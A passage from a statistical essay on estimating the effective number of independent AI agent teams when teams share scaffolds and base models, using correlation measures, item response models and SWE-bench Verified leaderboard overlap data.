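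They also tested one vote per institute and one vote per country. The code and family weights reduced the overall difference between the two rounds, measured across six climate feedbacks, from 67 to 37 units. Weighting by institute increased it to 92, and weighting by country to 82. A model's institute or country is evidently a poor guide to where its code came from. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, give examples of how one vote per institute can count too much or too little. A model called FIO-ESM takes its atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code from another centre's model, so the rule would give two votes to nearly the same program. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies submitted a model with two structurally different oceans, and the rule would discard one of them. Counting AI teams by employer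 would have the same problem.

Giving each family one vote has problems. Some groups copy a model because it is good, and splitting one vote among the copies penalises the model for that. A lone outlier can get as much weight as a large, well-tested family. The boundaries between families are also partly a matter of judgement. Kuma and colleagues gave their two largest families separate votes because the families had grown so large and diverse, even though both descend from one model of the 1980s. Anyone sorting AI teams into families would similarly have to decide whether a heavily modified copy of an open-source scaffold starts a new one.

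### The best score

The effective number used so far describes the precision of an average. The same ten teams have a different effective number if the evaluator wants the best result from any team.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten independent teams will on average score 1.54 standard deviations (σ) above the mean. If the teams' scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the shared error shifts all scores equally, so only the teams' own errors separate the best from the rest. Those errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) × σ, or 0.71σ, so the best of the ten will on average score 1.54 × 0.71σ = 1.09σ above the mean. The expected best score is 1.03σ above the mean for four independent teams and 1.16σ for five, so the effective number of teams is between four and five for the best score, compared with 1.8 for the average score.

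The effective number for the best score has no ceiling in this model. A hundred teams with the same correlation would have an expected best of 1.77σ, about what 16 or 17 independent teams would get, while their effective number for the average would still be just under two. Someone searching for a high score can therefore gain from adding similar teams long after the additions have stopped making the average more precise.

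The ten correlated teams have the same expected best score as four or five independent teams, but that score is less reliable because a bad shared error lowers all ten results at once. Its standard deviation is 0.82σ, compared with about 0.7σ for the best of four or five independent teams. The comparison also assumes normally distributed scores, which favors the ten teams because it allows a lucky team to score arbitrarily high. If the common scaffold lacks a tool that some tasks require, no team using it will solve those tasks, however many teams try.

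### The union

For coverage, the effective number is the number of independent teams that would be expected to solve as many distinct tasks together as the group did. If θ is again the probability that a team solves a particular task, the probability that at least one of m independent teams solves it is 1 − (1 − θ)^m. The effective number is the m for which the sum of these probabilities over all tasks equals the number of distinct tasks the group solved.

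The earlier benchmark has 50 tasks that a team solves with probability 0.9 and 50 that it solves with probability 0.1. On average, one team solves 50 tasks, two independent teams cover 59, four cover 67 and ten cover 83. If ten teams with related scaffolds cover 67, their effective number for coverage is four.

The calculation has to use each task's own probability. If it used the average of 0.5 for every task, the ten related teams would seem to be worth only 1.6 independent ones, and even ten independent teams would seem to be worth only 2.5. A similar mistake can inflate the design effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) considers AI models that judge the same answer repeatedly. An accurate judge keeps accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones, so if we pool the two kinds of answer, its judgements will look highly correlated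 because they are right.

Even when all tasks are equally hard, the pairwise correlation does not determine the size of the union. For example, ten teams might share a scaffold, each with an even chance of solving any task and a correlation of 0.5 between any two teams' results. If the scaffold decides the outcome for everyone on half the tasks and has no effect on the rest, all ten teams will fail on 25% of tasks, as two independent teams would. If the scaffold instead shifts everyone's chances by an amount that varies from task to task, and the shifted chances follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities that vary, all ten will fail on 17.6% of tasks, as 2.5 independent teams would.

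| Effective number when ρ = 0.5 | 10 teams | 100 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Expected best score, normal model | 4 to 5 | 16 to 17 |
| Union, if the scaffold decides half the tasks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Union, if the scaffold shifts the chances | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The effective number of teams, 1.8, does not work in every formula. Putting it into the formula for joint failure gives 0.5^1.8, or about 28%, which is too high in both cases. Kaur warns against the same substitution with test prompts, because the design effect only corrects a variance, and recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with the beta distribution.

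The choice of n also needs care. Kaur counts a hundred attacks on a model by one expert, each informed by the last, as one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. By that standard, a team that starts from another team's notes does not make a fully separate attempt, even if it writes all its own code.

By contrast, the earlier pair of teams with opposite strengths covered 91% of the tasks. Matching that coverage would take about 3.5 independent teams if each team had a 50% chance of succeeding at each task.

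## Estimating the correlation from which tasks each team solved

The corrections for correlated teams all need a value for ρ, which is usually estimated from the solve matrix, the record of which tasks each team solved. Two teams' results are correlated if they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This correlation is easy to calculate, but it is hard to work out how much of it comes from shared scaffolds, prompts and base models, because any two teams will agree on tasks that are very easy or very hard.

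### From two rows to a correlation

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Team A solves 60, Team B solves 50, and both solve 45. That leaves 15 tasks that only A solves, 5 that only B solves and 35 that neither solves.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two teams' zeros and ones. We take the share of tasks that both solved, subtract the share we would get by multiplying their success rates, and divide by the two standard deviations:

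φ = (0.45 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.15 / 0.245 = 0.61.

With more than two teams, we calculate phi for every pair and take the mean. In the earlier example of four teams and six tasks, phi is 1 for the two teams with identical results and 0 for the least similar pair, and the mean over all six pairs is 0.51. By Kish's formula, the average score of the four teams would be as precise as the average of 1.6 independent teams.

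Phi can reach 1 only if both teams solve the same number of tasks. Team B solved 50, so it could have shared at most 50 solved tasks with Team A, which would have given a phi of 0.82. The cap is much lower when the scores are far apart. If one team solves 90 tasks and another solves 10, phi cannot exceed 0.11, even if the stronger team solves everything the weaker one does. A low phi between a strong team and a weak one is therefore poor evidence that they work independently.

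The tetrachoric correlation avoids this cap. It can reach 1 whatever the two teams' scores are, which makes it useful for comparing pairs of teams with different gaps between their scores. It treats each result as a hidden continuous quantity, such as how close the team came to a solution, that counts as a success above some threshold. It assumes that the two teams' hidden quantities are jointly normal and finds the correlation between them that would produce the observed counts, which is 0.84 for Teams A and B.

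However, its normal assumption is hard to check with only zeros and ones. If Team B had solved nothing that Team A missed, the estimate would jump to 1, even though this could easily happen by luck on a small benchmark. It is also the wrong correlation for Kish's formula, because the variance of an average of zeros and ones depends on phi, the correlation between the zeros and ones themselves.

### Solve counts, eigenvalues and the bootstrap

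A quicker method needs only the number of teams that solved each task. If n independent teams all solve every task with probability p, that number has a variance of np(1 − p). If the teams tend to succeed and fail together, more tasks are solved by nearly everyone or nearly no one, and the variance rises to

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the design effect again, and ρ is now the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two teams' results on the same task. In the four-team example, the six tasks had 4, 3, 4, 1, 1 and 0 solvers. The variance of these counts is 2.47, and it would be 0.99 if the teams were independent. The ratio is 2.49, so ρ is (2.49 − 1)/3, or 0.50, close to the mean phi of 0.51.

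Analysts often estimate ρ with a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own solve probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and they base the estimate on how widely those probabilities vary. The number of teams limits how many quantities they can estimate from the solve counts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* considers items of two hidden kinds, each with its own success rate. An analyst needs at least five yes-or-no ratings per item to estimate the two rates, the mix of kinds and the correlation within each kind. Likewise, an analyst with solve counts from only four teams could not separate the effect of having two kinds of task from the effect of the teams having something in common.

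Both the mean phi and the intraclass correlation reduce the matrix to one number, which can hide clusters. For example, one group of ten teams might consist of two sets of five identical teams, with no correlation between the sets, while in another group of ten every pair has a correlation of 0.44. The mean correlation is 0.44 in both groups, and Kish's formula gives an effective number of 2.0 for both.

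Eigenvalues can tell them apart. A correlation matrix can be broken down into separate patterns of success and failure, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation one pattern accounts for. The participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, counts the patterns that matter. It is 2.0 for the two sets of identical teams and 3.6 for the evenly correlated group. (This is the kind of count that Pennell and Reichler made for climate models, so it does not measure the precision of an average.)

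*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses the participation ratio to estimate how many different things a benchmark measures. For SWE-bench Verified, with 134 agents and 500 tasks, the ratio was 7.9. A random matrix of T tasks and N agents would give about TN/(T + N), which is 106 here. Sha and Zhao found that binary data roughly double the ratio, and a tetrachoric correction lowered the 7.9 to about 4.

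Sha and Zhao first subtract each task's average success rate, which removes whatever all 134 agents have in common. The ratio of 7.9 therefore measures the variety of the differences between agents, and doesn't show that the 134 are equivalent to eight independent agents, or four. If they were copies of one program that differed only by luck, the subtraction would leave only random noise, and the ratio would be far higher than 7.9. An evaluator interested in what the agents share should calculate the ratio without that subtraction.

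We can use a bootstrap to find the margin of error for any of these estimates. We draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, recalculate phi, and do this a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, which for Teams A and B would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.76. Each draw must keep all the teams' results on a task together, since separating them would destroy the correlation we want to measure. We also shouldn't draw teams with repeats, because a team drawn twice would be perfectly correlated with itself. If some tasks are closely related, such as bugs from the same project, drawing whole projects is safer.

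### How much of the overlap is difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee showed that even independent teams will have correlated results if some tasks are harder than others. A phi of 0.61 between Teams A and B could therefore come from differences in task difficulty rather than a link between the teams. To tell these apart, we need a null model, which is an explicit account of how much agreement independent teams would show.

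The simplest null model treats all tasks as equally hard. It predicts an overlap of 0.60 × 0.50 × 100 = 30 tasks, which is 15 fewer than the actual overlap. Now suppose other evidence shows that 50 of the tasks are easy and 50 are hard, and we repeat the calculation for each half.

| Tasks | Number | A solves | B solves | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 48 | 44 | 42.2 |
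| Hard | 50 | 12 | 6 | 1.4 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 50 | 43.7 |

We would therefore expect independent teams to share 43.7 solves, only 1.3 fewer than the actual 45. Difficulty accounts for about nine tenths of the excess overlap. Subtracting each team's success rate within each half from its results and correlating what remains gives a residual correlation of 0.12. Even that may be due to chance, because the overlap between two independent teams with these scores would typically differ from 43.7 by about one task.

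The remaining uncertainty comes from how we split the tasks by difficulty. If we had called tasks easy because A and B solved them, we would have explained their agreement with a difficulty label based on that same agreement. A finer split also tends to reduce the residual correlation. With a hundred groups of one task each, the null model would predict the overlap exactly and the residual correlation would disappear, whatever the teams had in common.

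### Do language models make the same mistakes?

This choice matters a great deal in research on whether separately developed language models fail in the same ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, it took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer, so that accurate models would not seem alike just because they were right.

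When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face data, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. Those effects are small compared with the overall level of agreement. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

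Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the roughly 3,000 HELM questions that both missed, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain such a match, so comparing wrong answers can reveal connections that developers have not disclosed. A solve matrix doesn't allow this comparison because it records only that both teams failed, not what they answered.

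In a third dataset, 20 models rated 60 résumés for 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each use a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants were rejected by every employer, compared with the 0.3% expected from 20 independent employers. Five or six independent employers would also reject about 20% of applicants everywhere if each applicant had a 25% chance of an interview with each employer. But some applicants may be a poor fit for the job, and the calculation counts their shared rejections as dependence too.

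Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA from an earlier one, error consistency. Error consistency is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, minus the share expected from their accuracies, divided by the largest value that difference could take. Teams A and B agree on 80 of the 100 tasks, and we would expect 50 from their scores, so their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. It reduces to error consistency when the data show only success or failure.

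They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain this trend and concluded that it was not a significant factor, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. That check concerns the rise in similarity with accuracy. It does not tell us how similar independent models would look in the first place. (Both studies also found that AI judges tend to be too generous to models that make the same mistakes as they do.)

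### A null model with difficulty

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure did not account for some questions being harder than others and some wrong answers being more tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg is an author of both studies.

The estimate uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare test-takers and questions. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Multiplying a model's ability by a question's discrimination, subtracting the difficulty and converting the result with the normal curve gives the probability that the model solves the question. If the models are independent, knowing that one model solved a question does not change this probability for another.

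Jo and colleagues first estimated all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the results. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, scored 0 or 1, and corrected for any model that did better or worse than predicted on average. Finally, they correlated the remainders for every pair of models. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer counted as an item that is hard to get right. A second version, with one item per question, gave similar results.

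They applied this to HELM, with 72 models, and to the Hugging Face data, with 451. On the same data they also calculated Kim and colleagues' measure, a version of CAPA without the probabilities, and a restricted model in which every item was equally hard. All three showed widespread excess agreement. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models went from a strong positive correlation to a slightly negative one.

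Jo and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the models are nearly independent, because the difficulties came from the same models whose independence was in question. To show the problem with models they could control, they trained 57 simple predictors to guess from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which average many decision trees. The forests should fail in similar ways, but when Jo and colleagues fitted the null model to them alone, the residual correlations were little more than noise. The correlations appeared as they added other kinds of predictor, and finally 25 artificial ones that succeeded at random. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM looked unrelated when analysed alone, but correlated once models from other companies were included.

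Suppose we measure each task's difficulty by the share of n teams that solved it, and subtract that share from every team's result. The n residuals on each task then add up to zero, so the covariances between teams must cancel the teams' individual variances. If those variances are equal, the average residual correlation between teams is −1/(n − 1), or −0.11 for ten teams, whether the teams are independent or share nearly everything. The residual correlations can still show that some pairs are more alike than others, such as when seven of the ten teams resemble each other more than they resemble the other three.

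Item response models are less crude than this, but they have the same weakness. When the models being studied are alike, the estimated difficulty is very low for questions they all pass and very high for questions they all fail. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can make any pattern of results look independent, and that a more varied set of models and questions constrains the estimates more tightly. In their data, the residual correlations shrank towards zero as they allowed for more separate kinds of ability, up to 64.

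Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, repeating the analysis with other reasonable ones, and investigating any disagreement. When they allowed two kinds of ability in the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to the subjects they were good at. They took this as evidence of some real dependence. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one that mostly tracked accuracy, and they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to work.

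### When every team uses the same scaffold

If ten teams run the same model in a scaffold that mishandles every task with a long log file, all ten will fail those tasks. An item response model fitted to their results will attribute the failures to task difficulty, leaving little or no residual correlation. An evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the teams are independent after correcting for difficulty, because the correction removed the effect of the fault they share.

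In the earlier four-team example, Task 5 would look as hard as Task 6 if the fourth team, which used its own scaffold, had not solved it.

The best remedy is to estimate task difficulty from teams outside the group. If teams with other scaffolds have attempted the same tasks, we can fit the difficulties to their results and then check whether the ten teams fail together more often than those difficulties predict. The outside teams should use the same base model as the ten teams if we want to isolate the scaffold's effect, and different base models if we want to detect the base model's weaknesses.

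Another option is to judge difficulty from the tasks themselves. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the tests, the reference solution and the state of the code. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success was given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictor scored 0.84 for tasks it had not seen, against 0.72 using only each agent's average success rate. An item response model fitted to all the results scored 0.945.

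That estimate of difficulty is useful but not fully independent of the teams. Ge and colleagues trained the predictor on difficulties inferred from agents' results on other tasks. If all those agents did poorly on tasks with long log files, the predictor could learn that long log files make a task hard. Using human completion times would avoid this, although tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for AI.

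### Separate terms for base model and scaffold

If the same base models and scaffolds appear in different combinations, we can try to measure their contributions separately. Ge and colleagues did this with publicly available results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, and GSO, which asks agents to speed up programs. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but their components often do. The model is

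log-odds of success = base model's ability + scaffold's ability − task difficulty.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and adding one unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7.

To test it, they hid the results of some agents whose base model and scaffold each appeared in the remaining data, but not together. The AUC for these new combinations was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench. Predicting from each task's average success rate gave 0.852 and 0.839, while item response models that had seen all the results reached 0.949 and 0.935. An agent's base model and scaffold therefore predict which tasks it solves nearly as well as its own results do.

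Ge and colleagues take this as support for adding the two abilities together. But when they replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC fell only from 0.939 to 0.937, so the test barely distinguishes between quite different theories of how the components combine. They also warn that the two abilities may become harder to separate as developers train models for particular scaffolds. The method excludes agents that use several base models or an undisclosed one.

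Estimated ability varied more among base models, from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, than among scaffolds, from −3.0 to 1.5. The estimates for individual scaffolds are unreliable because 46 of the 72 appeared only once, and a scaffold's quality can't be separated from the skill or luck of the only team that used it. Scaffolds that appeared once with a strong model tended to get high values.

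A more basic limitation is that the equation gives each scaffold the same ability on every task, so it describes how much the scaffold raises or lowers a team's score but not which tasks it helps with. Under this equation, two teams with the same scaffold would still be independent once we knew their scores and the tasks' difficulty. To measure dependence, we would have to add a term for how well each scaffold suits each task, and another for how well each base model does.

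Suppose that, after accounting for ability and difficulty, 30% of the remaining variation comes from how well the scaffold fits the task, 20% from how well the base model fits it, and 50% from each team's own choices and luck. On the hidden scale behind the results, two teams would then have a residual correlation of 0.3 if they shared only a scaffold, 0.2 if they shared only a base model, and 0.5 if they shared both. The calculations for families of teams require values like these. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks get solved without improving the score, which is some evidence that the scaffold's fit with the task contributes to this variation.

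We could estimate these terms only if several scaffolds had been tried with several base models. If every team used the same scaffold, its poor fit with a task would lower every team's odds on that task by the same amount, as greater task difficulty would. No amount of data from that scaffold could separate the two effects.

### Noise between runs

An AI agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with no change to its code. This randomness makes teams look less alike than they are. Even if two teams ran the same system, their phi would be below 1, because their results would differ by chance on some tasks.

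The size of the effect depends on the system and the tasks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven open-weight models judged the same answers ten times each. On the easier of the two question sets, the correlation between one model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. If repeated runs of an agent had a correlation of 0.50, two teams with a phi of 0.45 would be almost as similar as two runs of the same agent.

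The natural yardstick is therefore a team's correlation with its own rerun. An old correction by the psychologist Charles Spearman divides the correlation between two teams by the geometric mean of their correlations with their own reruns:

corrected correlation = φ(A, B) / √[φ(A, A rerun) × φ(B, B rerun)].

If Team A's results have a correlation of 0.8 with those of its rerun, and Team B's have a correlation of 0.7 with those of its own, correcting their phi of 0.61 for luck in individual runs gives 0.61/√(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.82. Provided the runs are independent on each task, this is the correlation between A's and B's chances of solving a task.

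Difficulty also inflates a team's correlation with its own rerun. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about the intraclass correlation for repeated runs of one agent, which rises if the agent becomes more consistent but also if the tasks vary more in difficulty. We should therefore remove the effect of difficulty from all the correlations before dividing. Teams A and B had a residual correlation of 0.12 after this adjustment. If each had a residual correlation of 0.5 with its own rerun, the corrected value would be 0.24, which is still low.

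Two runs per team are the minimum, and more are better because the correction is unstable with few runs and can produce a correlation above 1. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates intraclass correlations only from combinations with at least three completed runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates a success rate for each task from repeated attempts before averaging over tasks, and we could correlate those per-task rates between teams.

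The estimated correlation also depends on how a leaderboard combines runs. For Terminal-Bench, Ge and colleagues counted a task as solved if an agent succeeded in at least half its attempts. Chance affects a majority result less than a single run, so the same two teams will usually look more similar in a matrix of majority results than in one of single runs.

We should correct the correlation for noise if we want to know how similar two teams' methods are. To estimate the precision of an average of single runs, we should leave the noise in, because it is part of each team's own error and cancels as we add teams. Noise also enlarges the union of solved tasks, since a second run of the same system may solve tasks that the first one missed.

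### What one matrix cannot show

So far we have correlated results across tasks. But Kish's formula for the average score uses the correlation between the errors in teams' whole scores. To measure that directly, we would have to repeat the entire exercise many times and see whether the teams' scores rose and fell together.

Phi, without adjusting for difficulty, is the right correlation to use in one case, when the tasks are a random sample from a large pool and we want to know how much the average score depends on which tasks we drew. Difficulty belongs in the correlation here because a new draw with more easy tasks would raise both teams' scores. With a phi of 0.61, Teams A and B together give only slightly more protection against an unlucky draw than either would alone.

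For elicitation, we instead want to know how far the teams fall short of what the model can do, and whether they fall short for the same reason. Suppose a scaffold has a fault that divides the odds of success on every task by 2.7. In Ge and colleagues' equation, this lowers the scaffold's ability by one unit. But if every team uses that scaffold, raising the difficulty of every task by one unit instead would give the same predicted probabilities. A team that solves a typical task half the time would have solved it 73% of the time without the fault, but no team's results would reveal this. Reruns would not help, because they would contain the same fault.

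To detect such a shift, we have to change what the teams share and run the exercise again. For example, an organiser could give the same teams a different scaffold in each round. One extra round can expose a large fault, but estimating the correlation between scores takes many more. Even with ten rounds, the estimate for two unrelated teams would have a standard error of about 0.33. Most evaluators will run fewer, so they will usually have to try a range of values for ρ and check whether their conclusion holds.

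## The SWE-bench leaderboards

SWE-bench suits these methods because its maintainers publish which tasks each entry solved. Researchers at Princeton University released the benchmark in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each begins with an issue, such as a bug report, that a developer later resolved by changing the code. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change, and must write a patch. The grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second checks that the rest of the program still works. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

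The Verified leaderboard uses 500 of these tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks in 2024, with three engineers per task, and removed those with vague descriptions or tests that might reject a correct fix.

Entrants run their own agents and submit the results. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) warns that nobody independently verifies these runs, so a team could report the best of several attempts as if it were the only one. A row of the solve matrix may therefore show more solved tasks than the agent would solve in a typical run.

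### Who enters, and with what

The 99 Verified entries that Martinez and Franch traced used 50 distinct approaches and came from 46 submitters. Before we measure any correlation, the number of teams could be 99, 50 or 46, depending on what we count as a team. Companies submitted 65 of the entries, and three universities submitted another 17.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most common base model, used alone in 15 entries and with other models in nine more. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came next. It was the only model in 11 entries, none of which solved more than 47% of the tasks. From May to July 2025, every entry that took first place used a model from the Claude 4 family.

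Some entries combine several models. In one from Trae, a coding tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini wrote competing patches, and o1 chose among them. Such an entry shares a base model with any other entry that uses one of these four, so it does not fit into a single base-model family.

Scaffold families are just as hard to separate. Agentless, the fixed pipeline that OrcaLoca builds on, has three other derivatives: a simplified version called Agentless Lite, a version with an added map of the code, and one that Meta wrote to test a model of its own. The DARS entry extends SWE-agent. CodeR belongs to two families, because it took some of its actions from SWE-agent and its code search from AutoCodeRover.

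The names of the entries give some idea of how often popular scaffolds recur. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) lists 107 Verified entries up to December 2025. At least nine have the open-source framework OpenHands in their names, and at least seven have SWE-agent. The OpenHands entries solved from 46.8% of the tasks with Devstral Small, a small open-weight model, to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4.5. Teams that share a scaffold can therefore get different scores when their base models differ this much.

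*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found 48 entries that all used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that lets a model run commands in a terminal. For an evaluator who wants to know how much a better scaffold could achieve, these entries count as 48 trials of one scaffold.

Teams with separate code are also linked because they often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench itself. Badertdinov and colleagues worry that this tuning fits the scaffolds to the benchmark's quirks. It would also make the teams more alike, since each keeps the changes that help on the same tasks.

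### How much the leaders overlap

Liu and colleagues analysed the 134 Verified entries with published task results at the end of July 2026. The newest dated from 2025. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and one of them was Sonar's Foundation Agent running Claude Opus 4.5.

| Entries compared | Solved by all | Solved by none | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 414 |
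| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 440 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 449 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 459 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 465 |

The paper reports n_eff, the number of tasks that some of the compared entries solved and others did not. It is 36 for the top two entries and 164 for the top ten. Only these tasks can help to rank the entries. Despite its name, n_eff is not an effective number of teams, and it is a poor measure of independence. Two completely independent entries that each solved a random 99% of the tasks would disagree on only about ten of them, so their n_eff would be about ten.

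We can calculate effective numbers of teams from the same table. The results that follow are arithmetic on the published counts, and Liu and colleagues did not report them. The top two both solved 378 tasks, or 75.6%, and each solved 79.2%, so

φ = (0.756 − 0.792²) / (0.792 × 0.208) = 0.78.

Kish's formula gives an effective number of 2/(1 + 0.78), or 1.12, for their average score. Across new sets of 500 similar tasks, the average of the two scores would vary only slightly less than either score alone.

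The top two entries differ in outcome on 36 tasks, compared with a median of 61 for neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. If two entries each solve 75% of the tasks and differ on 61, their phi is 0.67 and their effective number of independent teams is about 1.2.

For the top ten entries, we can estimate the design effect from the number that solved each task. They solved 77.3% of tasks on average, for 3,865 solves in total. The 285 tasks that all ten solved account for 2,850 of these, leaving 1,015 for the 164 disputed tasks, or about six each. We can't tell from the summary counts how evenly those solves are spread, but the design effect must lie between 5.6, if every disputed task had about six solvers, and 8.3, if every one had either one or nine. The average of the ten scores is therefore worth between 1.2 and 1.8 independent scores.

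Their coverage tells a similar story. Each of the ten fails 22.7% of the tasks on average, and all ten fail 10.2%. If all tasks were equally hard, the number of independent attempts m that would leave the same share unsolved is the solution of

0.227^m = 0.102,

which is about 1.5. Ten independent entries with the same average would have left essentially nothing unsolved. They would also have agreed much less about what they could solve, with only about 38 tasks solved by all ten instead of 285.

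Liu and colleagues measure overlap by nesting, the share of the weaker entry's solved tasks that the stronger entry also solved. Among the 16 entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the median nesting is 0.935. If each entry had solved a random set of tasks, it would be 0.774, the stronger entry's success rate.

| Tasks solved | Entries | Median nesting | Expected from scores | Approximate phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
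| 370 or more | 16 | 0.935 | 0.774 | 0.71 |
| 300–369 | 38 | 0.913 | 0.708 | 0.70 |
| 200–299 | 48 | 0.828 | 0.530 | 0.63 |
| 100–199 | 23 | 0.712 | 0.370 | 0.54 |

The last column, which is also arithmetic, divides the gap between observed and expected nesting by the largest it could be. For two entries with equal scores, this is the same as phi. On that scale, the stronger entries are more alike. The undivided gap is widest for the weakest entries, but an expected value of 0.774 leaves little room for a larger gap. With a phi of 0.71, ten entries would count as about 1.35 independent entries for the average score, which is inside the range we got from the solve counts.

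### What difficulty could explain

The tasks differ in difficulty, but all of these figures assume they are equally hard. Suppose any competent team would solve the 285 tasks, no team could solve the 51, and every team had a 62% chance of solving each of the other 164. Ten fully independent teams would then produce almost exactly the counts in the table, and their effective number for coverage would be ten instead of 1.5.

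We cannot take the ten at face value either, because this account sorts the tasks by the same results it is supposed to explain. The totals for the top ten are compatible with anything from heavy dependence to none. We can learn a little more from the top two. Discarding the 336 tasks on which all ten agreed leaves 164. Each of the top two solved 111 of these, and both solved 93, whereas independent entries would have shared about 75. The phi between the two on these 164 tasks is 0.50.

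That remaining correlation could still come from difficulty, since some of the 164 tasks are surely harder than others. To produce 0.50 on its own, difficulty would have to vary a great deal among them, with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points in the chance of success. This is possible if many of the disputed tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. A better test would fit the difficulties to entries outside the top ten, although many of those share the same base models. (The finding by Ge and colleagues that ability and difficulty predict most results on this benchmark is a further reason to expect difficulty to explain much of the overlap.)

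The lower-ranked entries are more informative about whether the leaders had reached a limit. Of the 51 tasks that the top ten all failed, the next forty entries solved 16 between them. Across all 134 entries, 30 to 32 of the tasks remain unsolved, so entries below the top ten solved about twenty of the 51.

Some of these successes were probably luck, because 124 further attempts will occasionally solve a task even if each attempt has only a small chance of success. But anyone who concluded that those 51 tasks were beyond AI because the top ten all failed them would have been wrong about two in five, which lower-ranked entries solved.

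### One model, nine scaffolds

If the overlap comes partly from shared components, changing a component should change the results. The largest range Liu and colleagues found was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored between 168 and 317 tasks in nine scaffolds. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores ranged over 99 tasks in eight scaffolds, and GPT-4o's ranged over 78 in six. The median range for models with at least two scaffolds was 78 tasks. For different models in the same scaffold, the median range was 60 tasks.

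They also fitted a simple equation to the scores:

score = overall average + scaffold effect + model effect.

The scaffold effects ranged over 37.6 percentage points and the model effects over 47.9. The equation accounted for 98.9% of the variation, but it had 16 adjustable numbers to match only 20 scores, one for each combination of the 10 scaffolds and 7 models in the data. Random scores would have given a fit of about 79% on average, so the 98.9% is weaker support for treating the two effects as separate than it appears.

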